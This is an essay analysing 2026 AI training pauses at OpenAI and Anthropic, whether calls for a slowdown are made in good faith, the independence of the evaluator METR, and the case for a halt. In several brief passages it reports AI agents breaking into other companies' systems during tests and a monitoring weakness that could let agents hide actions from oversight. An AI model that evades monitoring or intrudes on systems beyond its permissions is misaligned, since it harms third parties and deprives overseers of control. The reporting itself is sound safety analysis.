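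According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

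OpenAI resumed training three weeks before announcing it on October 23. A rival that had paused in response to OpenAI's pause and relied on public announcements could have lost those three weeks.

#### Two releases that did not go ahead

On September 28, while that pause was under way, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. By mid-November, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index, so giving up one release had not kept OpenAI behind for long.

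Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a security test that summer. Zuckerberg used the delay to suggest that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The delay supports his view that a company can hold back a faulty model by itself, but it is not evidence that every company would do so or would recognise the fault in time.

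#### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is the longest halt to training in the table. In the announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off the run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it unlike OpenAI's pauses.

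Anthropic is moving well over 100 people from work such as reinforcement learning and pretraining to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

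*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause had happened. Nobody outside had seen the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its security work is good enough. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, before Anthropic presented it as part of a slowdown. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

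A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raises a different doubt, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its time and chips on their later training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the company would lose much less than six weeks. According to NDTV, the prospectus explained the delay as protection against theft of weights and intellectual property. Such a delay is a good safety measure, since a stolen model would be as hard to recall as an open-weight one, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason for it.

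Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect misuse. It still updated the Mythos and Fable models it already sold, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, just before the company listed its shares.

### Did rivals follow, or gain?

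There is little sign that any company slowed down because another had. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) says they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but it reports no matching delay by OpenAI.

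This is disappointing for what Amodei calls his "Race to the Top" strategy. He says it works partly through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. On the day Amodei proposed admitting outside evaluators, OpenAI did promise to do so. But evaluators cost a company much less than a long halt in training, so Anthropic's rivals may admit evaluators and leave Anthropic to halt alone.

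There is no clear evidence that rivals profited from the pauses. OpenAI held back training in August, released Astra in September and had a good quarter. Anthropic had a worse one, which Zvi links to Astra's quality, customers' dislike of several Opus models and problems with how Fable retains data, none of which is a pause. When Anthropic's six-week delay became news on November 30, its shares rose by about 7%. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The rise may therefore have had little to do with the delay, but investors did not treat six weeks as a disaster.

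### How severe a test were the pauses?

Two companies have held back for weeks or months despite competition, which refutes the strongest version of the claim that companies cannot stop alone. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models twice in just over two months, for 25 days in all, and was level with the leader by mid-November. Anthropic kept its best models from most customers for four months, and its revenue more than doubled in a single quarter.

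But the pauses were too short to show whether a long one would be ruinous. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, an 11-day halt would set a company back about 0.4 points and a six-week halt about 1.6. Epoch's margin of error for a leading model is about three points either way, so the index might not show even the six-week loss.

The November delay is the most serious case because six weeks is longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in September. If the delay was real and OpenAI kept up its normal speed, Anthropic could expect its next generation of models to arrive after OpenAI's. The loss would not show by December, because Anthropic was delaying only the start of pretraining, with further training and testing still to come. Customers would notice only when the new model would otherwise have gone on sale.

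The companies also chose these pauses themselves, presumably picking ones they thought they could withstand. Each pause allowed something important to continue, whether sales of existing models, smaller training runs or work on the next release. The companies' survival is therefore weak evidence of how they would fare in a halt that deprived customers of better models for a year.

Six weeks is about a quarter of the six months the Future of Life Institute's letter called for in 2023. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. If Anthropic extended its delay into the spring and kept its customers and staff after OpenAI released a stronger model, that would be much better evidence that a company can stop alone and stay competitive.

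## Is the call for a slowdown made in bad faith?

A company that has really paused may still want a wider slowdown for reasons it would rather not discuss. Critics suspect four such reasons and often conflate them. The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks AI companies talk about danger to help sell their shares. He and Sacks both think a slowdown would shield the leaders from competition. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, with help from evaluators who are too close to it. Finally, some people who fear AI themselves think the companies want credit for caution while they keep racing.

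Each charge predicts something about how the companies behave.

| Charge | What to expect if it is true | What to expect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hype before listings | Warnings that grow louder as a share sale approaches, then fade | Similar warnings long before the sale and after it |
| Protecting incumbents | Terms that hold rivals back at least as much as the leaders | Leaders who accept limits that let rivals catch up |
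| Regulatory capture | Support for rules that are cheap for large firms, and for friendly evaluators | Support for rules that bind mainly the large firms, and for evaluators who embarrass them |
| Credit for caution | Publicity for cheap measures and retreat from expensive ones | Expensive restraint that continues when nobody rewards it |

### Hype before the listings

On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay came out, Burry told his followers on X to consider "how self-serving it is", Asianet Newsable reported. He called talk of dangerous AI "hype & puffery" ahead of the companies' share sales. According to its article *Anthropic Valuation At $965B Could Swallow Domino’s, Clorox* (2026), he thought the hype was covering for slower growth.

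The timing of Amodei's essay fits the charge of bad faith. When he published it, investors expected Anthropic to list within weeks, and its quarterly growth was falling from 145% to less than 50%. The founders also had money at stake. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price of $83.

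However, that was less than 2% of what they owned, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell more, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hype that lasted only until the listing would have helped them little. They still want a high share price, but they need it in late 2027, when investors will know much more about whether the models are as powerful as Anthropic said.

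The warnings also began long before the listing. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely, and they had no product until 2023. Sacks's own criticism of Anthropic supports this timeline. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in May 2025 he complained on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, about Anthropic's "pattern of trying to grab headlines", and gave its earlier warnings about biological weapons as an example. Anthropic therefore can't have invented the warnings for its flotation, but it could still have had a financial motive, because a private company that needs billions of dollars from investors is nearly always selling shares.

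The warnings continued after the shares went on sale. At the opening-bell ceremony on November 19, Amodei said that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. Eleven days later he announced the six-week delay.

OpenAI is a harder case for Burry. It filed confidentially in June to sell shares, but Altman then ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that the focus on safety made this an "ill-advised moment". Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that Burry saw the postponement as more hype, since it gave OpenAI time and strengthened the story that its technology was dangerously powerful. If he counts both an early listing and a late one as signs of hype, the timing is not evidence for his view. Altman may simply have waited because OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and few executives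 would choose that moment to sell shares.

The prospectus is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Anthropic spent dozens of pages on risks, including the loss of human control over AI, but companies list every risk they can think of because investors may sue over the ones they leave out. In the same document, Anthropic predicted that AI would transform the economy more than electricity or the internet had.

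Other critics deny that frightening people is good for business. The investor Gavin Baker says that Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI and increased opposition to data centres. WGCU reports that technology shares fell after November's midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to crack down. Burry and Baker could both be partly right if the warnings impress buyers of Anthropic's shares but hurt the rest of the industry. But the warnings are a risky way to sell shares, because an investor who believes them should also expect strict regulation.

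### Protection from competitors

Burry argued in the same post that "competition is coming up fast" and that a slowdown would benefit the incumbents. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. It claims that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and that the gap will close on its own unless Washington keeps it open. That figure is Epoch AI's average for the best open-weight models from any developer. Meta was further behind in September, and Epoch's estimates do not show the gap closing.

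The charge of bad faith depends on Anthropic and OpenAI gaining from a slowdown. They would gain only if it also restrained their competitors, because a leader that slows down alone loses its lead. Amodei's proposed limits on frontier companies might do that. If the limits applied only to the most capable models, a company further back could catch up but not overtake, which would benefit a leader that expected to lose first place.

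If a slowdown mainly helped the two leaders, we would expect the companies trailing them to oppose it. Zuckerberg does, and so does Huang, whose chip sales depend on the race. But Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei, although their companies trailed Anthropic. Both companies also have a financial interest in Anthropic, because Musk's rents chips to it and Google holds a stake in it that The Tech Portal values at more than $100 billion. Their support is therefore poor evidence that a slowdown would be fair to competitors.

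Whatever the leading companies wanted, they had done little to organise a cartel by September. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) quotes a White House official complaining that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything".

### Baker, Amodei and regulatory capture

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture well before anyone at the company called for a slowdown. In October 2025 he described a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker. The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Baker appeared on *All-In*.

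Baker said that several people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not denied it. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, Baker then withdrew the claim but repeated the criticism behind it, that Amodei keeps describing AI as dangerous enough to need regulation and that regulation inevitably concentrates power in a few companies and politicians.

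Amodei replied on X on August 15. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quotes him as calling this "a false choice". He wrote that people in Silicon Valley assume regulation means capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. He said Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported, he said, exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only cutting-edge models. His example was a California bill that places transparency requirements on large AI companies.

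He also rejected Baker's complaint about his tone, saying that the public distrusts companies and governments in general. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised, which he said was "totally on us".

Amodei was describing his own company's record, so critics should check his account against the text of each bill. If he is right, these laws bind Anthropic and its largest competitors and exempt small firms, which is roughly the opposite of what Sacks alleges. Townhall argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and startups cannot. An exemption solves this problem only until a startup trains a frontier model, which is also when it becomes a threat to Anthropic. How much that matters depends on what the rule requires. Publishing safety information is fairly cheap, while waiting for a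 government agency to approve each model could ruin a young company.

Sacks is angriest about the idea of requiring approval for AI models. Hassabis had proposed an oversight body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf, and Amodei supported him. Sacks called the self-regulation "a total fig leaf" for a government agency that would test and approve models before release. He predicted long queues and nicknamed the agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Townhall cites as a warning the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not approve a single new trunk carrier in 40 years.

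That precedent is worrying, because a regulator that must approve every entrant can keep entrants out. But Anthropic would also have to wait for approval, and most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. It would gain from the delay only if the regulator favoured it or it could survive the wait better than others. Kahn adds that many industries remain competitive under safety rules. He cites San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants, though he concedes that the big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

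The behaviour of the other large labs counts against Sacks. Xataka reports that most of them, but not Anthropic, signed an open letter in which Huang asked the US government not to impose severe restrictions on frontier models. If regulation were an easy way for incumbents to keep out competitors, Anthropic's biggest rivals should have wanted it too. Sacks can answer that Anthropic expects to comply with the rules more easily than its rivals would.

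The best evidence on his side is that Amodei's September essay, according to Townhall, asks Congress for transparency and audits but does not mention product liability. Liability grows with the harm a company's products do, so it would cost Anthropic more than an audit. The omission is what we would expect if the capture charge were true, though it doesn't show that Amodei opposes liability. Anthropic could weaken the charge considerably by supporting strict liability as well as audits.

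### Who pays METR?

Amodei named METR as the kind of evaluator he would admit. Sacks doubts METR's independence because of its connections, some documented and some alleged.

The alleged conflicts of interest concern money. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a long post by the Substack author Kevin Bass, whose claims Protos had not checked. Bass argues that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds Anthropic shares that help fund the philanthropic organisations Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that both organisations support METR. Moskovitz answered that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which could have been worth over $7 billion in May. The head of Coefficient Giving said that the shares had not gone to his organisation.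 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of Dario Amodei.

Some of the staff links are easier to confirm. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told her that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. People in the industry reply that the field is small and that former lab employees know best how to test a model.

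METR says it is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses any conflict it cannot remove. It takes no money from frontier companies, though they give it free access to their models. It also says on its fundraising page that it cannot accept donations from these companies' employees or at their direction. An earlier rule was less strict. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, but not senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. She conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

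The stricter rule does not address Bass's allegation, because Moskovitz is linked to Anthropic through shares, not a job. If his foundation does support METR, it has more money to give away when Anthropic does well. The free access is a more ordinary problem, because a company that dislikes an evaluator's report can offer less access next time.

METR has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including weaknesses in its internal monitoring. A sceptic will say that these findings helped Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. A harsh METR report on Anthropic would be much better evidence against Sacks's view, while a suspiciously gentle one would support it. But even proof that METR was biased would only be a reason to choose another evaluator. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rival labs would have little reason to be lenient, though a company might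 not want competitors examining its models so closely.

### Credit for caution

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, four days before Amodei called for a slower pace. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces a thread in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

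Coxon agrees with the companies about the danger, so his charge differs from Burry's. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him calling the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wants the labs to stop improving their models until they understand the ones they have, and he has suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

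Anthropic's record partly supports him. The company dropped its promise to pause, and the only part of Amodei's September plan that he adopted at once did not slow it down. But Anthropic had also withheld its best models for months, and it accepted a serious penalty in a dispute unrelated to pace. Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. A company that cared only about appearing principled might have given in.

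Coxon himself makes a milder accusation in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

Racing while afraid is consistent if a company expects its rivals to race whatever it does, as the payoff tables showed. It can also be very profitable. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced models, wrote that AI developers continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers. Someone can hold that belief sincerely and also find it convenient, since it gives them a reason to continue work that may make them rich. Few people can reliably tell whether the belief or the money motivates them.

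The belief that rivals are reckless deserves more scrutiny than the fear of AI does. Coxon told Mills that he had sometimes noticed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China at Anthropic, which could help people justify pushing ahead. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 are some evidence that Anthropic's main rival is not always reckless.

### What Coxon gave up

Saying something is easy whether or not one believes it, so people look for a costly signal, an act that shows a belief is sincere because someone who did not hold it would be unwilling to give up so much. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher is sincere. If 90% of sincere researchers and 80% of insincere ones would warn about AI, a warning raises the observer's estimate only to 53%. If 10% of sincere researchers and 1% of insincere ones would give up their shares to warn people,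 seeing a researcher do so raises the estimate from 50% to 91%.

Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four, so he left without any. Some Google researchers had also resigned over safety, but Mills notes that they did so after years of work and had presumably already received their shares. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI and could in theory profit if his warning made AI sound more valuable, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is an odd way to raise the value of its shares.

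Townhall is suspicious of Coxon for other reasons. It says he took a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, and that the first three accounts to spread his post belong to people whose groups get money through a fund connected with Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted. These details suggest planning, and Coxon had reportedly decided that his resignation could be useful in itself. But people who plan their publicity can believe what they say. Anthropic's investors would also have had a financial reason not to arrange this, because they expected to sell shares soon and Coxon was calling the company irresponsible.

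What Coxon gave up is evidence about his own sincerity, and only indirectly about the executives' sincerity. He says many of them tone down their fears for the press and "express fear privately", which is the opposite of hype. He was in a position to hear those private fears, and he no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises.

Two senior colleagues then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned. Both kept their jobs, so they gave up much less than Coxon did. However, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" solve the problem, which someone trying to raise the share price would have left out.

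The companies' sacrifices are harder to interpret, because a company can gain from restraint in ways that an employee who resigns cannot. Anthropic prospered while withholding Mythos. OpenAI gave up a listing that would have raised a lot of money, but its shares might have sold poorly after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Motive and truth

A roofer who says that a roof is about to leak may just want the work. That possible motive doesn't show that the roof is sound, but it gives the owner a reason to inspect it or ask someone who doesn't repair roofs.

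If a company would warn about AI whether or not AI was dangerous, its warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In May 2025, Sacks seemed to distinguish the danger from the companies' warnings about it. He said that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that the companies were hyping it beyond the evidence. To support the charge of hype, he needs evidence about the risk itself, which Amodei's motives don't provide.

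Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a speaker's word. Only Anthropic and OpenAI know what their unreleased models can do, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Motives also matter when a company proposes solutions. Amodei could be right that AI is dangerous and still prefer, without noticing, the remedies that burden Anthropic least. His essay's omission of liability therefore deserves attention even from people who share his fears.

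Critics of the warnings rarely mention that the same suspicion should apply to reassurance. A company that sells shares has at least as much reason to say it can make AI safe as to say AI is dangerous. Investors would surely rather hear Amodei's assurance that the risks can be made very small than Hubinger's estimate.

### The critics' own interests

Burry profits when AI shares fall. A 2025 filing showed that his fund held put options, which gain value when a share price drops, on Palantir and Nvidia. Asianet Newsable's *Big Short 2.0* values the Palantir options at about $912 million and the Nvidia options at about $187 million, together roughly 80% of the fund's reported holdings. According to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic’s IPO Filing Changes Nothing*, he still had bearish options in September 2026 and said that "if the spending stops or slows, it all comes apart".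 He therefore stood to gain by persuading investors that the warnings were puffery, and would probably also have gained from a real slowdown if it reduced spending.

Burry's options are also a costly signal that he sincerely thinks AI shares are overpriced. They do not show that he is right, and they have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. In October he told a reader that the technology was improving and that this had "nothing to do with any short thesis".

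Sacks invests in technology companies. Gizmodo (2025) discusses a New York Times report that he had more than 430 investments in crypto and AI companies while shaping government policy on both. Sacks called the report a "hoax". Baker and Altman defended him, and Altman said he was grateful to have him. The Axios reporter Dan Primack thought Sacks's positions matched what he had always believed, and that an active venture capitalist could hardly avoid such investments. The report concerns 2025, so it does not show what Sacks owned when he answered Amodei. But an investor with a large portfolio of AI companies would generally benefit from light regulation, just as Anthropic might benefit from heavier regulation.

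Less is on record about Sinofsky. The interview by Sinofsky and colleagues appeared on a16z's show, and a16z has an obvious interest in fewer rules for the technology startups it backs. That interest is a reason to check his arguments against someone else's, but we cannot infer from it what he personally stands to gain.

Smith's position is the oddest because his employer, Microsoft, supplies, partly owns and competes with Anthropic. *Michael Burry Asks Whether Anthropic’s Partners Are Polishing Its IPO Numbers* (Kollmann, 2026) reports that Microsoft was among the companies that bought Anthropic shares in the $26 billion private sale in November, and that it has a computing contract with Anthropic worth $44.9 billion. Microsoft also develops its own models. Smith told people who fear AI to take their foot off the accelerator, which could cost Microsoft money if Anthropic did it. That makes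 his advice a little more credible, unless he was confident that nobody would take it.

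## Should safety advocates join the demand that companies stop now?

Smith may not have expected anyone to take his advice, but some people who fear AI would be delighted if Anthropic did. Others who are just as afraid think an immediate stop by one careful company would be a mistake. The two groups disagree partly about how dangerous AI already is and partly about what such a stop would achieve.

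### What campaigners for a halt ask for

The journalist Garrison Lovely spent years writing *Obsolete*, a book about the AI industry, and for most of that time his main recommendation was to build a "pause button". In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, his response to the July letter, he explains that he dropped this recommendation because its main appeal was that hardly anyone could object to it. He now thinks the industry's whole aim is to make people obsolete, and that the public should organise to stop it. Progress in alignment would not satisfy him, because he questions what it would mean to align machines that replace all human labour in a world ruled by despots.

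PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a ban on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI (2024) says that individual countries (especially the United States), or even California alone, "can and should" start immediately. But it says that nobody can expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage for long while others carry on, so it wants a treaty.

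The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also wants a worldwide halt. Its *Summary* (2026) compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and finds that only one avoids an unacceptably high risk of catastrophe. In that one, humanity builds an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it for a long halt. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher says the halt has to be global because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

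None of this gives a company a reason to keep going. A campaigner can tell Anthropic to stop today and still think only a treaty will be enough. Extreme pessimism even strengthens the company's own case for stopping. In the two-company model with the same illustrative stakes, suppose catastrophe is 96% likely if both companies race and 95% likely if only one does. Racing is then worth −958 to a company and stopping −950. Removing one percentage point of risk was not enough to make stopping worthwhile when the chances were 51% and 50%, but it is now, because the prize the company gives up will almost certainly never exist.

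thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints a comparison by MIRI's Nate Soares. Experts disagree, Soares wrote, about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. They would be right to, unless all the traffic then moved to a worse bridge. That is roughly what defenders of Anthropic expect to happen if it stops.

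### Staying at the frontier

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to PC Gamer, it explained in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer carry out research on safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

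The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more cautious case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written when he left the grant-maker for the AI company in November 2025. He argues that a frontier company is unusually well placed to show others how to evaluate danger, share credible evidence of it and support suitable regulation. He weighs this against Anthropic's part in intensifying the race and bringing powerful AI sooner. He comes down in Anthropic's favour, partly because he feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without it, but he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He also considers it extremely important to restrain AI development, but he doesn't want to rely on restraint alone, because a pause mostly gives people time, and somebody has to use it to learn how to make AI safe.

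There is only modest evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals. Within a day, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but it did not match Anthropic's six-week delay. Some critics think the influence isn't worth having. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders have broken or quietly dropped safety commitments and lobbied against strong regulation. On that view, people should treat Anthropic as an ordinary company racing to build better models. Amodei would dispute the claim about regulation, since he says Anthropic favours rules that slow down the largest developers.

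Safety research depends less on staying at the frontier than Anthropic's policy implies. A company that stops training keeps the models it already has, so a six-month pause would leave its researchers with models six months old. It would also free staff and chips for safety research. After a pause of several years, the company would be studying obsolete models, and its rivals would have little reason to listen to it. The risk of falling behind is therefore a good argument against leaving the industry permanently but a poor one against pausing for a few months.

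It is weaker still for a company that does little safety research. According to thezvi, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote in August that, as far as he knew, about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on how to align and control AI that improves itself. Anthropic has a better claim, but some of the people it moved to safety work in November came from pretraining while it was delayed, which suggests that at least some safety work benefits from a pause.

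A larger problem is that the argument for staying in the race can justify racing at any level of risk. Suppose catastrophe is 10% likely if a careful company stays in the race and 12% likely if it leaves. By this argument the company should stay, and it should also stay if the chances are 60% and 62%, or 90% and 92%. A defender can accept this, because a two-point better chance of human survival is worth having whatever the total risk. But nobody can measure these risks to within two points, and the people making the estimate work for a company that profits from staying. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI can each conclude that the world is safer with their own company in the race, and both companies might then keep racing.

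The comparison also leaves out that stopping may have a greater effect as the danger grows. If catastrophe were 60% likely, a leading company that stopped and published its reasons would presumably alarm governments and rival researchers far more than it would at 10%. Others would then be more likely to follow, and Irving argues that they already would. The case for staying should therefore weaken as the risk rises.

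In 2023 METR suggested a way to stop companies from using their rivals as a routine excuse to continue. A company that thought its rivals were creating unacceptable risks could continue only after trying everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe, and keep pressing for limits on all developers, including itself. Few executives would want to make that statement unless they believed they had no better option.

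### Saving a pause for later

Some advocates want to pause later rather than now, because they expect companies and governments to tolerate only a limited amount of pausing and want to use it when it will do the most good. Stronger models would give safety researchers more realistic behaviour to study, and AI might by then do much of the research. One commenter quoted by thezvi now thinks an extra six months might be decisive. He used to think that slowing down was as pointless as briefly delaying a roller coaster, and that a year's pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but he changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew.

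Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes safety researchers 1.5 times as productive today and will make them five times as productive in a year, and that the world will accept only one six-month pause. Pausing now would produce as much safety research as nine months of work without AI, and pausing in a year would produce as much as 30 months. Waiting is better if the later pause has more than a 30% chance of happening in time.

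That chance could be low if AI speeds up AI development as much as it speeds up safety research. Samuel Hammond expects that once AI research is fully automated, models will make a leap as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. The line he fitted to past release dates also implies a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. Releases in the autumn were far slower, with seven weeks between Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, though Hammond suspects that companies will keep most new models private. Even at a tenth of the speed he expects, models would make nine such leaps before a pause began if a government took three months to arrange it.

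People who want to wait therefore need to say what they are waiting for, and they rarely do. Amodei comes closest, since he thinks models were too weak to be worth studying in 2023 but are worth studying now. By his account, the research that a pause was supposed to wait for can begin, so his remaining objections to a pause are about something else.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when to develop superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive now, who gain nothing from cures and other advances that arrive after they die. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm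 than good. Häggström calls arguments for acceleration in present circumstances "abhorrent".

Bostrom's late pause also assumes that developers can safely keep a very capable model while they study it. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so a pause that began just before full deployment would have come too late to prevent them.

Pausing also may not use up people's willingness to pause. OpenAI stopped more of its work in September than it had in August, and Anthropic's delay in November was longer than its pause in the summer. Campaigners argue that people become readier to accept a pause as the idea grows familiar, and that advocates must ask for a treaty years before they need it because treaties take so long to negotiate. PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. But the companies' pauses were short, and most followed alarming incidents. A year-long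 pause in which nothing happened might convince many people that the danger had been imaginary.

### Waiting for evidence

Advocates can avoid guessing the right date by tying a pause to evidence of danger. This appeals to more people than an immediate halt, because someone who thinks current models are safe can still agree to stop if tests show otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took roughly this position in July. He opposed making companies slow down for the sake of it, but he wanted rules forcing any company that failed its safety requirements to stop training frontier models until it met them.

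A rule for when to pause can require a company to stop when it finds evidence of danger, or to stop unless it has evidence of safety. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against people using its models to make weapons, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the decision had been about pausing, Anthropic would have continued throughout under a rule that required evidence of danger to stop, but would have stopped for at least nine months under a rule that required evidence of safety to continue.

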